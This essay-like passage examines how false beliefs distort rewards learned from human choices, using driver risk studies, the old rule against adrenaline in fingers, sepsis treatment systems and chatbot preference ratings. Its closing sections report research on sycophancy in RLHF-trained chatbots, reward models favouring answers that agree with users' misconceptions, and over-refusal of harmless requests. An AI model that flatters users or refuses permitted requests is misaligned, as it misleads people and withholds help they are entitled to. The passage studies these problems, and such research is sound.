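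Singh and colleagues describe the six-length driver as risk-averse, but a false belief about how often the car ahead brakes would explain the data equally well. In a minute of practice the car ahead made about 40 moves, of which only about 12 would have been braking, and someone busy steering could easily misjudge that share. People may also dislike not knowing the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black wins. No single belief about the unknown mixture explains why they prefer the first urn in both cases.

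### Drivers at a yellow light

Prospect theory, a widely used account of how people choose under risk, allows for distorted probabilities as well as unusual attitudes to gains and losses. As Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) explain in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, people generally feel a loss more than an equal gain, judge both against a reference point, and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used a version of the theory to predict drivers. In their model, a probability p of a loss gets the weight

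w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the weight equals the probability. At δ = 0.7, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 11 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance as about 86 per cent.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Stopping would make them late, and they would have to pay a fee. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red. If the fee is $40 and the chance of a red light is 5 per cent, accelerating is the better choice because it costs $25 on average. A driver who gives that 5 per cent chance the weight of an 11 per cent chance will treat accelerating as if it cost about $55, and stop. A driver who weights chances accurately but believes that the chance of a red light is 11 per cent will also stop.

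Most participants stopped even when the chance of a red light was only 5 per cent and accelerating was better on average. The prospect-theory model predicted this behaviour much better than the softmax rule with true probabilities. When the chance was 95 per cent and stopping was the right choice, the two models did about equally well. The choice of model matters for a self-driving car waiting to turn left, which has to predict whether the oncoming driver will stop.

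In one version of the question, the researchers told participants that the chance was 5 per cent, and most still stopped, so ignorance of the odds is a poor explanation, at least for that version. Yet the fitted model represented these drivers as overestimating the chance of a red light. They may have disliked running red lights, whatever the fine, and the model had no term for that. Designers who expect false beliefs can therefore mistake something people value for an error about probability, which is the opposite of the mistake in the bridge example.

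The model also needs the true probabilities and rewards as inputs, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. If a driver has a false belief about one particular junction, the model can only represent it as part of her general attitude to risk, and will predict that she is just as timid at every other junction.

Simulations by Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues in *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* show that a route may reveal little about the attitude to risk behind it. Their agents crossed a grid by paths ranging from a bold one called "Fast" to a very cautious one called "Hide". The algorithm knew the rewards and had to infer each agent's attitude to risk. When the researchers fitted one agent using a different type of formula from the one that had produced its behaviour, the algorithm still reproduced the agent's most likely path exactly. Another type of formula made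 the agent look more risk-averse than it was.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A further problem with driving demonstrations is that people may not want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. The students later returned as passengers and rated four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognize their own driving.

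On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and many misjudged how they drove. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent had failed to identify their own. The preference for caution depended on the situation. When a slow car forced a lane change, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and one of them complained as a passenger that the car "gave a lot of room".

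The sample was small, but a larger survey found something similar. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports that most of the 352 people surveyed by researchers at Florida Atlantic University wanted self-driving vehicles to drive as they do, but less aggressively.

A reward learned from the students' driving would therefore differ from one learned from their ratings as passengers, and neither is clearly right. The students may have underestimated the risk as drivers because they felt in control, or overestimated it as passengers because they did not. They may also have judged the risk correctly as passengers but found close gaps unpleasant. A system that learned only from their driving would give most of them a car that drove less cautiously than they wanted. If it relied on their descriptions of their own driving style instead,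 many of those descriptions would be wrong.

### Driverless taxis

Passengers can now rate rides in real driverless cars. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its taxis up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas. They reported that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a survey published in early 2025 by AAA, the American motoring organization, 61 per cent of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 per cent said they would trust one.

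Much of that fear is probably out of proportion to the risk in these taxis, but the survey and the crash comparison don't measure the same thing. The crash comparison comes from Waymo, covers the places where the company chose to operate, and is based on few serious crashes. The survey covered self-driving vehicles in general, some of which may deserve less trust. Saying "I would be afraid" is also not an estimate of probability, since someone could accept all of Waymo's figures and still hate sitting behind an empty driver's seat.

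A car would learn very little about serious crashes from riders' ratings, because hardly any rider experiences one. If a taxi has one serious crash every 20 million miles and the average ride is five miles long, only one ride in four million includes a serious crash. Riders rate what they can feel and see, such as sharp braking or a lorry that seems too close. Suppose the car brakes hard for a child hidden from the passenger by a parked van, and the passenger gives the ride a low rating. A reward model trained on many such ratings will penalize hard braking, even when it is needed to avoid hitting someone.

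The ratings would also depend on who was willing to ride. People who are afraid mostly stay away, so the first riders are likely to be unusually trusting, and a car trained on their ratings could take too many risks. If the company recruited nervous riders to balance the sample, it would get lower scores for the same driving, and the reward model might favour wider gaps and lower speeds that made rides longer without making them safer. The nervous riders' scores would probably rise as they got used to the car. Designers could avoid part of the problem by estimating the danger of each manoeuvre from crash and near-miss records and using the ratings only to learn how much people mind a bumpy or alarming ride.

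## Medicine: clinical safety rules that outlived their evidence

Doctors learn many safety rules in training that they rarely have a chance to test. For most of the past century, medical students learned never to inject adrenaline (epinephrine) into a finger. Surgeons mix adrenaline with local anaesthetic because it narrows blood vessels, which reduces bleeding and makes the numbness last longer. A fingertip depends on a few small arteries, so teachers warned that narrowing them could kill the finger.

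### How adrenaline got the blame

*Conceptual origins, current practice, and views of wide awake hand surgery* (Lalonde, 2017) traces the rule against injecting adrenaline into fingers to the years before 1948, when surgeons numbed fingers with procaine. Bottles of procaine had no expiry date, and old stock could turn as acidic as pH 1. Some fingers died after these injections. Doctors blamed the adrenaline that surgeons often added, and an influential 1944 textbook by Sterling Bunnell helped entrench the rule. Students learned a rhyme against using adrenaline in "fingers, nose, penis and toes".

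The early evidence was thin. *Epinephrine-Containing Digital Nerve Block* (Hong, Moontasri and Ratliff, 2021) dates the first report of finger death after a local anaesthetic to 1931. The four patients in that report had received procaine and a tourniquet, not adrenaline. According to *Blog and Podcast Watch*, a review of online teaching for emergency doctors, all the evidence for the rule came from about 50 patients treated before 1949. Only 21 had received adrenaline, and the concentration was known for four. Lalonde adds that more fingers died after procaine alone than after procaine with adrenaline. This gives no reason to single adrenaline out, but it doesn't prove that adrenaline was harmless, because nobody knows how many fingers surgeons injected each way.

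Surgeons who broke the rule produced better evidence. Between 2002 and 2004, nine surgeons in six cities recorded every planned injection of dilute adrenaline into a hand or finger. Lalonde's team reported in 2005 that none of the 3,110 patients lost any tissue or needed phentolamine, a drug that reverses adrenaline's narrowing of blood vessels. With that many safe cases, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. *Risk-Stratified Use of Topical and Infiltrative Local Anesthetics in High-Risk Dermatologic Surgery*, a 2026 review, adds 2,797 finger injections from 23 studies and more than 200,000 operations on feet and toes, with no tissue loss that doctors attributed to adrenaline. If the risk is similar in toes and fingers and the surgeons missed no cases, it is probably below 1 in 60,000.

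Some studies also had a comparison group. NEJM Clinician (2011) summarises a study of hand surgery patients in which none of the 611 who received adrenaline developed gangrene, and they did no worse than the 500 who had anaesthetic alone. In the randomized trial *Do not use epinephrine in digital blocks*, one of 31 injections with adrenaline needed topping up, against five of 29 without it. Neither study was large enough to measure a very rare harm. *Blog and Podcast Watch* reports that no fingers died among 186 people who accidentally injected themselves with the pens that treat allergic shock, which contain adrenaline more than 100 times as strong as the surgical mixture.

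There is some evidence that adrenaline can harm fingers. *Finger Amputation After Injection With Lidocaine and Epinephrine* (Ruiter, Harter and colleagues, 2014) describes a healthy 16-year-old who lost a fingertip after a dermatologist injected the mixture to remove a wart. Hong, Moontasri and Ratliff describe a similar amputation, but the doctor had also frozen the wart, which can itself damage tissue. Lalonde reviewed five recent cases in 2017 and did not find adrenaline a convincing cause in any of them. Some of the injuries looked like burns, which patients can get by putting a numb finger in very hot water, and none of the doctors had tried phentolamine. Lalonde also checked the circulation in each fingertip before using adrenaline, so the good results may not apply to patients with poor circulation. Adrenaline may therefore carry a small risk, but telling doctors never to use it in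 fingers was bad advice for most patients.

The rule against injecting adrenaline into fingers survived long after some surgeons stopped following it. As a student in 1975, Lalonde noticed that most hand surgeons in Ottawa routinely broke it, despite the textbooks. Yet in 2011 *Subcutaneous Single Injection Digital Block with Epinephrine* reported that many specialists still opposed the practice, and in 2021 *Accidental digital epinephrine injection injury* still called it controversial. Surgeons who obeyed the rule never injected the drug into fingers, so they never saw fingers survive it. Their patients often endured a painful tourniquet, sedation, fasting and extra tests, which adrenaline can make unnecessary.

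### What a system would learn from the surgeons

No published study appears to have trained a system on surgeons' choices about adrenaline, so the effect of those choices on a learned reward is inferred from theory. Suppose a surgeon believes adrenaline kills one finger in 100, and she considers a dead finger 1,000 times as bad as a tourniquet. If a tourniquet counts as a loss of 1, she expects a loss of 10 from adrenaline, so she usually chooses the tourniquet. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from adrenaline is only 0.01.

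As with the driver and the bridge, designers who assume that the surgeon knows the true risk will infer either a penalty of about 10 for putting adrenaline in a finger or an inflated penalty of a million for a dead finger. If they infer the adrenaline penalty, the system will keep recommending the tourniquet, even to a surgeon who trusts phentolamine to save a pale finger. If they infer the inflated penalty for a dead finger, the system might advise against a useful operation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the finger, because it would count that chance as a loss of 100 instead of the surgeon's 0.1.

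Better medical evidence would make this mistake worse. If the designers shared the surgeon's belief about the risk, they would correctly infer that she values a finger at 1,000. As studies lowered the designers' estimate to 1 in 100,000, the value they inferred from the same choices would rise to a million.

The result would also depend on where the records came from. If surgeons at one hospital leave adrenaline out of 95 finger injections in 100, the softmax rule with β = 1 scores adrenaline 2.9 points below the plain anaesthetic. At a hospital where surgeons leave it out of only 20 in 100, the same rule scores it 1.4 points above. The two groups of surgeons might care equally about their patients' fingers and differ only in what they were taught.

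### An exaggerated allergy and an overlooked pain

Many doctors have also wrongly believed that people with a shellfish allergy will react to the iodine in contrast dye, which makes blood vessels and organs show up on scans. People with this allergy react to proteins in shellfish, not to iodine. Patients with any serious allergy are somewhat more likely to react to contrast, but those allergic to shellfish are at no greater risk than those allergic to other foods. A system that learned from doctors who withheld contrast because of shellfish allergies could penalize its use in these patients and steer them towards less informative scans.

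False beliefs can also make doctors overlook harm. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) surveyed 222 white American medical students and residents. About half thought at least one of 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and white people was possibly, probably or definitely true. For example, 40 per cent of first-year students and 25 per cent of residents accepted the false claim that Black people have thicker skin.

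The trainees then read two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations for the Black patient were less accurate. Those who accepted few rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment recommendations showed no racial difference. The differences in pain ratings roughly cancelled out, so the trainees as a whole showed no clear racial difference in them. The study is correlational, and it measured written answers about invented patients rather than treatment of real ones.

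Hoffman and colleagues distinguish between doctors who recognize a Black patient's pain but don't treat it and doctors who don't recognize it. Prescription records alone cannot separate these cases. Suppose a doctor rates a pain of 8 as a 5 and prescribes a mild painkiller. A system that assumes she knew the pain was an 8 can explain her choice only by inferring that she cares less about this patient's relief, or that strong painkillers are worse for this patient. If it acted on either inference, it would keep undertreating the patient's pain even if someone measured it correctly. Hoffman and colleagues could examine the doctors' beliefs because they asked for pain ratings as well as prescriptions.

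### What language models repeat

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models make the same claims by putting nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude, five times each. All four gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness. GPT-4 correctly answered every time that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold, but Claude sometimes described a biological difference. These results do not show how the errors entered the models, which had learned from vast amounts of text before anyone rated their answers. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected some of the mistakes.

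Deb and Rodman (2024) repeated Hoffman's test on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*. GPT-4 accepted 9 per cent of the false statements and Gemini Pro 24 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the original trainees. Average pain ratings did not differ significantly by race. Across people and models together, accepting more false statements was associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients. Deb and Rodman found no sign that this association differed between people and models, but their estimate for GPT-4 was too imprecise to show much about that model.

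The newest and largest test found no racial bias in pain ratings. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave medical cases to 17 models, some of them with several settings. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested through a name. They also measured how often a model's answer changed when the question stayed the same, to avoid mistaking random variation for bias. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main survey of models showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and all the differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point out of 10.

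The opioid results were less certain because they came from a smaller study in the same paper, which could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended opioids. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 per cent across models. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small ones, not those companies' most capable.

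Other racial errors persist. In the 2026 study *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 patient cases across 18 diseases. Both substantially over-represented Black patients in many of the diseases. In another 2026 study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy when it diagnosed from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small ones, but the researchers made 108 comparisons, so about five could have appeared by chance.

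### Recovering a doctor's beliefs from her decisions

If doctors' choices reflect false beliefs, designers could try to infer the beliefs as well. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, developed a method for this called INTERPOLE. It describes a doctor who cannot see directly what is wrong with a patient. She gives each possible condition s a probability b(s), and she revises these probabilities after each visit:

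new b(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

Here a is her action, such as ordering a scan, and z is the result. T contains her beliefs about how patients move from one condition to another, and O contains her beliefs about how often each result occurs in each condition. ∝ means that the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Both T and O may be wrong, so together they serve as her internal dynamics.

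A second formula connects her beliefs to her actions:

P(a | b) = exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ′‖²)

Each action has a reference point, μₐ, and she is most likely to take the action whose reference point is nearest to her current belief. The number η measures how consistently she does so. The algorithm searches for the starting belief and the values of T, O, μ and η that best fit the recorded results and decisions.

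Hüyük and colleagues tested INTERPOLE on a simulated doctor who trusted a diagnostic test too much. She declared a patient healthy only when she was about 90 per cent sure, which usually took two negative results. A rival method that used the test's real accuracy estimated her threshold at about 70 per cent, while INTERPOLE correctly recovered the 90 per cent.

A calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the doctor starts at 50 per cent and thinks each negative result triples the odds that the patient is healthy. After two negative results, she puts the odds at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If each result really multiplies the odds by only 1.5, they are 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. An observer who assumes she knows the true odds will think her reckless, when she is careful but misinformed. This is direct evidence, though from a simulated doctor, that a fitted model can mistake a false medical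 belief for a lower standard of caution.

The researchers then applied INTERPOLE to records of 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which examined its participants every six months. The conditions were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. The fitted model suggested that 6.5 per cent of patients had received a late diagnosis and that 19 per cent of scans may have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians who looked at an example preferred the inferred beliefs to a plain list of tests and results, and seven also preferred INTERPOLE's account of the decisions to a reward function.

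The results from real patients need more caution. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 at predicting who would get a scan, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A neural network trained only to imitate the decisions scored 0.61. Many of the scans were also scheduled under the project's protocol, so some of the "decisions" may not reflect any doctor's judgement. Nobody knew what the doctors had believed, so the researchers could not check the inferred beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues say that the method does not identify anyone's real intentions.

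INTERPOLE would also handle the adrenaline rule poorly. A surgeon who never injects adrenaline into fingers leaves no record of how she would revise her beliefs after doing so. The algorithm could reproduce her choices by placing the reference point for adrenaline far from any belief she holds, but that would not show whether she expects the injection to kill the finger.

### Learning from outcomes instead

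Designers can define a reward by what happens to patients instead of inferring it from doctors' choices. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and his colleagues introduced in 2018 for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, so a doctor's exaggerated fear of a drug did not directly affect it.

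The developers trained the system on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. It recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, whereas the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its recommendations. This is encouraging, but the death rates could also be lower because doctors and the system agree more often about patients who are easier to treat.

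Doctors' beliefs still determine which treatments appear in the data. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained sepsis policies on data from 19,275 patients and found that the policies tended to give the sickest patients very little treatment. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. Almost none had been left untreated, so the data couldn't show how badly they would have done. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment, which had hardly any record, above aggressive treatment, which had a poor one. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were on this team.

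Researchers usually evaluate a new policy on old records by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched it. For each decision, they divide the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy, then multiply these ratios to get the patient's weight. If the new policy always picks one treatment in any given situation, a single mismatch reduces the weight to zero. The average patient in these data had 13 decisions. If each decision independently had a 50% chance of matching the policy, only about one patient in 8,000 would match throughout, or two or three in the whole set.

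Even an absurd policy can score well. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of withholding treatment from all critical patients. Doctors almost never do this, so the evaluation would give almost no weight to the critical patients who died.

The opposite error can also occur when doctors use a feared treatment only as a last resort. Many of the patients who receive it will die, and the treatment will look deadly unless the records show how ill they were beforehand. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

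To reduce the danger of untested treatments, the AI Clinician's developers excluded any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the data. This sensible safeguard can also preserve a taboo. At a hospital where nobody injected adrenaline into fingers, a system with the same safeguard could never recommend it, however good its definition of reward. If surgeons had tried it 100 times and blamed the adrenaline for one injury that was actually a hot water burn, the system would learn a risk of 1 per cent.

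Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician in 2019 after examining the treatments it would give individual patients. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded that the system showed how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations from intensive care data. According to a trial registration copied on the website Syfrah, the investigators then tested the system's safety by showing off-duty doctors batches of patient data, so that its advice could not affect anyone's care.

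More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a system on the narrower question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. In records of about 10,000 patients from 227 other hospitals, the system would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 per cent. The odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions matched the system's rule, after adjustment for differences between patients.

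Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for hidden differences between patients in several ways. In one check, they looked for an apparent effect of following the rule on whether patients died in an odd or even time block, which no treatment should influence. Such checks can expose some errors but can't replace a randomized trial. The large gap between 87 and 31 per cent might mean that doctors are too wary of vasopressin, or that they had reasons to withhold it that aren't in the records. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed randomized trials of such systems because their clinical effect was still uncertain. Most studies had developed models without testing them on new patients.

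### Lawsuits and patients' wishes

Doctors may also be cautious without holding a false belief. A surgeon may know that adrenaline is safe but fear that if a finger died for any reason, a court would blame her for breaking a famous rule. If she puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 and considers a dead finger followed by a lawsuit a million times as bad as using a tourniquet, her expected loss from using adrenaline is 10 times as bad as using a tourniquet, the same as for the surgeon who believes the rule. The inflated penalty would then describe her preferences accurately, but it would still be a poor guide for a system meant to serve patients, because much of it reflects her own interest in avoiding a lawsuit.

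The two explanations are hard to tell apart from changes in practice. Many surgeons adopted adrenaline after the studies of the 2000s, which suggests that false beliefs had held them back. But the same studies would also help a surgeon defend herself in court, so the surgeons may have switched because they were less afraid of being sued. Lalonde mentions other obstacles, including habit, resistance from anaesthetists and surgeons' feeling that their patients need sedation. Some patients do want to be asleep, and a system should respect that, but a surgeon's assumption that all of them do may be another false belief.

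Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested such explanations in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), which examines how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit from testing. They also failed to test many high-risk patients, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die.

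Fear of lawsuits, or payment for each test, could explain the unnecessary tests but not the missing ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that doctors were misjudging risk, partly because they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. To check whether doctors knew something about the untested patients that the records left out, the researchers compared shifts on which similar patients arrived but doctors tested more or fewer of them. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts with more testing did better afterwards, which is hard to explain if doctors on the other shifts had good reasons not to test similar patients.

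This approach works because enough doctors order the test that researchers can compare its results. It could not have settled the question about adrenaline at a hospital where every surgeon obeyed the rule.

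## Chatbot ratings: shared misconceptions and exaggerated caution

People who rate chatbot answers usually don't see what happens to anyone who follows the advice. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether her son can swim straight after lunch. One answer says he can, and the other says he should wait an hour because swimming on a full stomach causes cramps that could drown him. This safety rule is familiar but has no good evidence behind it. A rater who believes it will choose the second answer.

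Developers fit a reward model to many such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. They usually start with a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, and modify it to give a score, r(x, y), to an answer y to a request x. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other:

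r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log [P(y₁ preferred) / P(y₂ preferred)]

The rater's belief about swimming can affect her choice in three ways. If the developers ask which answer is more accurate, she will pick the one with the myth. If they ask which is less harmful, she will overestimate the chance that the boy drowns. And if their guidelines tell her not to reward answers that encourage dangerous activities, she can follow them conscientiously and still choose wrongly, because she has to decide which activities are dangerous. The guidelines may also contain a myth, in which case even raters who know better will put it into the data.

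A rater can also overestimate how many askers have bad intentions. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The answer provides 1 unit of benefit if the asker wants to avoid poisoning herself, and causes 500 units of harm if she means to poison someone else. If one asker in 10,000 has bad intentions, the expected harm is only 0.05 units, so the chatbot should answer. A rater who knows as much about cleaners as anyone, but thinks one asker in 100 has bad intentions, expects 5 units of harm and prefers a refusal.

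### Why voting does not help

Developers can ask several people to judge the same pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. This works well when raters make mistakes independently. If each of five raters is wrong with probability 30 per cent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

But if 70 per cent of the rater pool believes the swimming myth and chooses accordingly, a majority of five will be wrong about 84 per cent of the time, by the same formula with 0.3 and 0.7 swapped. With 51 raters, the majority is wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time when errors are independent and about 99.9 per cent of the time when the myth is shared.

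Voting also increases the myth's advantage in the reward model's scores. The advantage is 0.85 if developers train the model on the individual choices, which favour the myth by 7 to 3, and 1.64 if they train it on majority verdicts, which favour it by about 84 to 16.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, likewise argue that if stress biases raters in one direction, the bias can survive averaging even when they judge independently. They propose a hypothesis and a way to test it, but don't show that stress has this effect. They also warn that quality checks based on agreement between raters will not remove a shared bias. With the swimming myth, a check that dropped people who often disagreed with the majority would drop those who knew the truth.

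Training the chatbot on the reward model can then spread the error further. Developers usually raise the reward while keeping the chatbot fairly close to the way it answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal version of this method, in which

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(k r(x, y))

and k measures how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose a chatbot warns about cramps in 20 per cent of its answers, and the reward model gives all those answers one score and all the others another. With k = 1, training raises the share to 37 per cent if the reward model learned from individual choices and to 56 per cent if it learned from majority verdicts. With k = 2, the shares are 58 and 87 per cent.

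The result depends heavily on how the chatbot answered at the start. If it gave the warning in 1 in 1,000 answers, even the most damaging of these combinations would raise that share to only 2.6 per cent. Shapira and colleagues likewise show that a chatbot changes little if it already assigns a high probability to the right answer.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers have studied sycophancy much more, a related problem in which a chatbot tends to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The swimming example differs in that it depends on the rater's beliefs rather than the user's. The two problems overlap when a rater shares the user's mistake.

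In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in a public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

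Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to assess both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user, minus how often it was the one that agreed less.

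| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. They add that a reward model could still learn the wrong lesson from raters' good choices. If users are usually right and raters reward agreement for that reason, the model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right.

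Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer an answer that repeats a user's error either because they find it kinder or because they believe the error themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Testing this would be useful because only the second reason involves a false belief on the rater's part.

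Replacing human raters with AI judges may not help. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them more flattering and had people, reward models and AI judges choose between the two versions. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

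Developers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose. Developers would need to know which beliefs are false, and the penalty has no effect on a myth that the user never mentioned. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show that removing one bias can strengthen another. When they penalized long answers, answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a similar side effect.

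### Tests with common myths

No published study appears to have tested directly whether reward models prefer common myths about health or safety because raters believe them. The closest is another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a well-known set of test questions, and a podcast that debunks health fads, and GPT-4 generated the rest. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers then compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

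The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception higher than an unexplained correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers compared the unexplained corrections with the best of 4,096 agreeing answers to each question, which they picked using a similar reward model.

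Sharma and colleagues also showed five crowdworkers each pair of answers, one agreeing with the misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. We would expect this if raters' own false beliefs affected their choices. But the experiment tested whether people could tell persuasive truths from persuasive falsehoods, and did not establish what they had believed beforehand. The user had also stated the misconception each time, so raters who chose the agreeing answer may just have preferred agreement. And Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness but on an AI's judgements of harm, so raters' fears could have affected its harm scores only indirectly.

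Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, including some from TruthfulQA, and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's doubt about the right answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct facts. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

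A better test would ask about the myth without revealing what the user thinks. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) already has 817 questions, on health, law and other subjects, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Is tap water safe to drink?", to which the correct answer is that it depends on where you are. Researchers could write two equally polite and detailed answers to each question about danger, one with the myth and one without, and see which the reward model scores higher. They would also have to survey the raters to find out whether the model scores a myth higher when more of them believe it.

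Standard tests of reward models do not settle the question. The factual part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) checks whether a reward model prefers accurate answers, but relies on GPT-4o to decide which are accurate. If GPT-4o accepted a myth, a reward model would lose marks for rejecting it.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Many chatbots have refused safe requests, which could mean that their raters were too fearful. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 language models on about 1,100 requests that sounded harmful but were not. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88 per cent. These are old models, and the rates are little evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that at least one model had refused while they were building the test.

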